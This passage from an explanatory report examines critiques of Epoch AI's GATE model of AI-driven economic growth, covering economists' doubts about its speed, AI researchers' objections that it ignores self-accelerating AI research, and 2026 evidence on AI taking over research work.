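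AI already adds to growth, mostly by boosting demand as companies buy chips and build data centres, according to the IMF. Nearly all the growth in GATE comes instead from higher productivity, and the IMF considers it an open question whether the current boost will lead to that. The OECD thinks AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth if people use it more widely and intensively. Fewer than 10% of people now use it at work every day, and most firms that have adopted it haven't reorganised their work around it.

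Official statistics may miss some of the growth. Epoch AI estimated in August 2026 that they understate American GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points, because they leave out most of the income the chip company Nvidia generates in the United States. That is a large error for official statistics, but it is very small compared with a gap of nearly 20 points.

None of this refutes GATE's account of automation, because the 23% depends on investment that never took place. Epoch AI warns that the early years of a simulation can look quite different from the real economy. But the figures do show that the default run can't be read as a year-by-year forecast. A fairer test would put the world's actual AI spending into the model and compare the growth and automation it projects with what happens.

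### The follow-up that Epoch AI promised

Epoch AI launched GATE in March 2025 and promised a technical paper on the model's predictions "in the near future". Potlogea and Ho's essay came out three months later and discusses some of those predictions, but it is a newsletter article with a handful of results. The technical paper doesn't seem to have been published. In late November 2026, GATE's documentation still listed an analysis of which parameters matter most as a planned release.

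Epoch AI does not appear to have released a new version of the model either. In a February 2026 Epoch AI newsletter, *How close is AI to taking my job?*, one of its researchers treated the original online version as the current one. Epoch AI's economics publications from May to October 2026 include work on chips, AI prices and automated research, but nothing new on GATE. The original paper suggested several extensions, including a version with markets, wages and interest rates; limits on data and electricity; technological progress outside AI; and workers who can change jobs with some difficulty.

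The missing analysis matters because Potlogea and Ho say the results are less sensitive to the parameters than they previously believed. The essay shows this for only a few runs, but GATE has more than forty parameters, and some combinations make the simulation unstable. Rebuilding the model independently is also hard. In the February newsletter, the researcher asked Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code to recreate the online version from the paper and the original web page. The resulting site worked, but many of its results differed greatly from the official ones, and the change in GWP was far too small.

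## Why economists call the model too fast and AI researchers call it too slow

Economists who have examined GATE tend to find its growth rates for the next few years unbelievable. Some AI researchers think its projections are too conservative because the model leaves out the main way AI could speed up its own development. The two complaints concern different parts of the model, so both could be right.

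### The economists' case

Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, two economists who host a podcast on the economics of AI, discussed GATE soon after it came out, in an episode called *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. Both put the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 20% in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Reading the paper made Fradkin very slightly more open to the idea and Benzell slightly less.

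The economists expect AI to become very powerful, but they doubt that world output could reflect it so soon. Benzell imagines that AI arrives tomorrow that can match people at any desk job. Even then, nobody could build the robots and equipment for physical work by 2027, so AI could take over only the work that people can do remotely, which he guesses is a quarter of the total. He thinks 20% growth would require AI to take over all of it. The 20% is also a world average, so it has to include people who mine ore by hand in Africa and low-paid cleaners in India.

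GATE's own production equations partly support this argument. With the substitution parameter ρ at its default, unlimited AI labour on a quarter of all tasks could raise output by at most 33% if the displaced workers can't change tasks, or 61% if they can. To grow by 20% in a single year, the world would need to achieve between a third and two thirds of that maximum gain.

Benzell also tried to make the model produce slow growth. He set the compute needed for full automation to 10^41 FLOP, the highest value the website accepts, and growth still reached about 10% in 2030. He calls this run as pessimistic as the website permits, but he mentions changing only the compute requirement, so stronger Baumol effects or the add-ons might have lowered the figure. He argues that a model like this should allow for a future in which AI doesn't take off. That criticism is still fair, because every GATE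 simulation assumes that full automation is possible.

Fradkin reduced the FLOP gap from 55% to 40%, and the jump in growth came in 2028 instead of 2027. He finds it suspicious that a number nobody knows affects the result so much. But a one-year delay suggests instead that fast growth hardly depends on this number, which is closer to Benzell's complaint.

Both describe GATE's automation curve as a sigmoid, or S-shape. In the paper, the curve is flat at first and then rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. The mistake hardly matters, because there is little evidence for either shape. The Stanford economist Phil Trammell called this part of GATE "totally made up" in a conversation with Ho for Epoch AI's podcast, and Ho agreed that it was "pretty made up". Trammell's larger doubt is whether any amount of compute would guarantee full automation. He would rather wait until AI has completely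 taken over some real tasks and then extrapolate from that trend.

The *GATE* paper lists a possible physical constraint on training runs among the model's limitations. Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph found in 2024 that delays in moving data could severely limit training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. Even with software at its ceiling and maximum inference compute, full automation in GATE requires a training run of about 10^30 physical operations, which falls within that range.

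Benzell's main concern is how GATE handles saving. The model's planner decides how much of the world's output to invest, and growth depends heavily on that choice. Under full automation, the owners of capital would receive the roughly two thirds of income that workers now earn, so saving would depend on how much those owners spend. Governments can also change saving by running deficits. Benzell had told Besiroglu a year earlier to let users set the saving rate.

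This could change the results in either direction. People who expect to be rich later may spend more now, which would leave less to invest. But Potlogea raised the possibility, in his conversation with Garicano for Epoch AI's podcast, that people who fear AI will make their skills worthless may save more so that they own part of the companies that benefit. Users could test both if the model let them set the saving rate.

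Golub's review for Epoch AI is much more favourable. He recommended publication and could imagine the paper in a leading economics journal, mainly because it models the engineering of AI in such detail. He thinks the planner is a reasonable starting point but would add taxes and subsidies. He also notes that AI companies don't bear the full cost of the risks they create, so the world may not be investing too little in AI research after all.

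His only real disagreement is with treating digital workers as something that "accumulates". A company can switch a copy of an AI model on or off as needed, so he thinks algorithms, software and specialised equipment are what accumulate. Changing this would make the model easier to explain but probably wouldn't change its numbers, since GATE already calculates digital workers from computing power.

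Fradkin called GATE a better bridge between technologists and economists than they had before, because its assumptions are clear enough to argue about. Benzell agreed, though he doesn't consider it a practical planning tool yet.

### The AI researchers' case

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, reviewed GATE for Epoch AI. He thought it was better than earlier models at showing how money earned from automation pays for more chip factories. But he considered some of its assumptions "fatal" because, as far as he could tell, they amount to ignoring AI that works faster or better than people.

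GATE partly accounts for AI's speed, since an AI that works ten times as fast as a person can count as ten digital workers. But it doesn't model AI that does things no person could do, and training stops once AI can do every human task. Greenblatt also suggests that very capable AI could build chip factories faster, or eventually make chips in a completely new way. In GATE, the extra cost of expanding the chip supply quickly stays the same however capable AI becomes.

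Greenblatt also points out that GATE divides compute only between training AI and running it. He thinks research experiments currently use more compute than either training or useful inference.

He ran the website's 95th-percentile scenario, a preset with aggressive parameter values, and progress was much slower than in his own median forecast. He couldn't tell which settings caused the difference. He spent about three hours on the review and skimmed parts of the paper, but his main complaint fits the equations well.

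Potlogea and Ho treat the criticism from both sides as a reason for moderate confidence. This is weak support, because both sides can be right about different things. GATE may be too fast on the economy in 2027 and too slow on AI research, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

### How much the remaining tasks hold back output

GATE uses one value of ρ for every pair of tasks, and Benzell doubts that one number could describe them all. A hairdresser has to wash a customer's hair before cutting it, while a podcast is still worth hearing without a transcript. He doesn't see how anyone would measure whether trimming a hedge can make up for driving a bus. Fradkin points out that macroeconomists routinely make this kind of assumption.

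Benzell advises users to set ρ far below zero because, even if most tasks can substitute for one another, the few that can't will limit output. This seems a sensible precaution, given how much of GATE's early growth depends on the default value of ρ.

Golub objects that ρ, which sets how closely tasks depend on one another, never changes. AI that handles routine work makes experienced staff more valuable, but better AI may later replace or supervise them. Garicano described two 2025 studies that fit the first stage. One covered about 62 million workers and found that in jobs exposed to AI, employers hired fewer junior staff while senior employment kept growing. The other found falling employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in such jobs. GATE can reproduce this pattern, because automating some tasks makes the rest more valuable, but it can't represent a change in how closely tasks depend on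 one another. Epoch AI acknowledges that the real relationship is probably richer and changes over time.

Trammell questions whether work divides neatly into tasks. He gives an example from Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI, who had to explain something to him by email and then discuss it on a call. AI could have written the email faster, but she would then have had to learn what it said and which terms it used, so it was quicker to write it herself. Automating the email would have saved her time only if the call had been automated too, in which case it would have saved all of it.

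If much work is like this, the gains from AI will come later but more suddenly than GATE projects. That would undermine Potlogea and Ho's finding that growth takes off when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Trammell adds that the eventual gains could be larger, because one AI system could keep track of far more related work than one person can.

He also thinks something like the Baumol effect could continue after full automation. Growth in total output is an average over all goods, weighted by how much people spend on each. As a good becomes very cheap, people eventually have enough of it and spend a smaller share of their income on it, as happened with food in rich countries. If output of some goods grows by 50% a year and output of the rest by 3%, total growth is about 26% when the fast-growing goods make up half of spending, but about 8% when they make up a tenth. GATE can't show this effect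 because it has only one kind of output, and Epoch AI lists the simple treatment of demand among the model's limitations.

### Robots, equipment and slow adoption

GATE treats physical work and office work alike. Benzell thinks full automation would mean replacing practically all of today's equipment, and Fradkin expects that to be slow. He compares it to the switch to electric cars, which still make up only part of the world's fleet even though manufacturers know how to build them.

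GATE does not distinguish manual from cognitive tasks, though Epoch AI concedes that the difference is "likely to be particularly consequential" because AI has made slower progress in the physical world. Epoch AI left it out partly because nobody has good measurements of how much physical tasks are worth or what robot labour would cost. The model also leaves out training data, which is especially expensive to collect for physical work.

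How much this matters depends on ρ. Suppose that half of all tasks are physical and that AI gets no better at them. With the default ρ, unlimited AI labour on the other half could double output if workers can't change tasks, and roughly triple it if they can. With ρ at −5, the increases are only 9% and 72%. The larger figure in each case requires office workers to move into physical jobs, as in Garicano's example of a neurosurgeon who has to become a plumber.

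Slow adoption could delay the automation of even office work. Fradkin notes that with earlier technologies, companies spent years reorganising before the gains appeared in output. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz finds very fast growth plausible, but he worries that GATE leaves out regulatory, legal and social frictions. He thinks people most need to understand these frictions if AI doesn't take off. Epoch AI hopes to add some of them later, such as rules against automating the work of lawyers and judges.

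Garicano made a similar point to Potlogea and Ho. Regulators still have to approve new drugs, for instance, and doctors have to learn to use them. He thinks people in Silicon Valley overestimate how easily other organisations will adapt, because they judge by coding, where AI works best. But he wouldn't dismiss a very large acceleration.

Potlogea replied that they seemed to agree that sustained explosive growth "is perhaps not that plausible". He asked instead about a growth spurt of five or ten years, which might happen because AI starts out good at many things that people are bad at. Garicano thought it could happen, but said that as long as people have to check AI's work, their time limits how much it can produce. He expects output to jump suddenly once an AI lawyer can work alone, perhaps in one profession at a time.

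This position is more cautious than readers of Potlogea's essay might expect, but it doesn't contradict the essay. Five years of 30% annual growth would still make the world economy 3.7 times as large.

The two also discussed how automation could lower measured output at first. If legal and medical advice became free, people would be better off, but the money they now spend on it would disappear from GDP while the displaced workers looked for other jobs. Potlogea worried that people who feared for their jobs would stop spending and cause a recession. GATE has no unemployment or recessions of this kind.

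Adoption so far supports the economists, since few people use AI at work every day. But most of that adoption has been of AI that people supervise, so it is weak evidence of how fast companies would adopt AI that can do a whole job alone.

### Whether AI speeds up research

In GATE, technology outside AI never improves, so AI can't help invent a better battery or run a factory more efficiently. Fradkin thinks this makes the model too pessimistic in one respect, though he finds its growth figures far too high.

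In GATE, AI can speed up its own development only by making the world richer, so that more money goes into research, and this has little effect. If the world became ten times as rich and spent the same share of its income on software research, software would improve only about 38% faster, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. Quadrupling the 2025 pace would require spending about $100 trillion a year on software research, nearly the world's entire output.

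Some AI researchers instead expect a "software intelligence explosion," in which AI improves its own software, becomes better at research, and repeats the cycle without many more chips or much economic growth. Potlogea and Ho say that in GATE, software efficiency can rise by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the economy grows at absurd rates, such as more than 1,000% a year. They therefore consider this kind of explosion impossible in the model.

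The dispute depends on whether each doubling of software efficiency speeds up progress more than GATE's software ceiling slows it. A rough calculation with Epoch AI's figures assumes that AI does all software research on a fixed number of chips, so doubling software efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers. With the original estimate of 0.4 for λ, and 0.32 for φ, each doubling speeds up progress by about 6%. But the ceiling is only about 13 doublings away, so each doubling also slows progress by at least 7%, and there is no explosion.

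With a ceiling of twelve orders of magnitude, as the comparison with the human brain suggests, progress would speed up by only about half before the ceiling began to slow it. An explosion would need higher returns to research, or AI researchers that are both more numerous and much better than human ones. Greenblatt objects that GATE leaves out the second possibility.

The number of researchers who can usefully work at once may also be limited. Trammell points out that even an infinite number of engineers could improve an assembly line only so much in five minutes. AI might loosen this limit too, because one large system could coordinate its work better than a crowd of people. Tom Davidson, whose earlier model influenced GATE, studied the question in a 2026 paper. In its survey of research, *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes as demanding the conditions he identified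 for explosive growth.

AI companies already hand over much of their research to AI. Anthropic used a scale developed by Epoch AI to estimate that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March (Reuters, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*). Claude worked with people on more than 90% of the research but did no part of it fully autonomously. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, but the company says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

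Claude leads 26% of the work, but research may not be going much faster. If the tasks were done one after another and Claude did its share instantly, the whole process would speed up by only 35%. The Baumol effect applies to research too, because the tasks Claude doesn't do limit the overall pace.

Other measures also show AI getting better at research. In an Anthropic experiment described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude's choice of the next research step matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. According to the same article, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete now doubles about every four months, down from every seven.

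METR has also examined Anthropic's research from the inside. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July. Outsiders can't check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of what METR saw had several plausible interpretations.

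The AI researchers have the better case on this point. AI took on much more of the work of AI research in 2026 while the world economy grew at its usual pace. GATE cannot represent that combination, although it is unclear how much faster the research is going.

### GATE in academic research

Academic economists don't seem to have tested GATE or built on it yet, but some recent models include effects it leaves out. In *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025), for example, AI makes research more productive across the economy, so more effective AI permanently raises growth.

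*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) adds AI to DICE, a leading model of climate and the economy. In this version, AI automates tasks and raises TFP, and investment in AI responds to growth, as in GATE. Yet in a deliberately cautious setting, AI raises TFP by only 0.265% over a decade, less than half of Acemoglu's 0.66%. An integrated assessment model of AI can therefore produce very little growth or a great deal, depending on the evidence its builders use to set its parameters.
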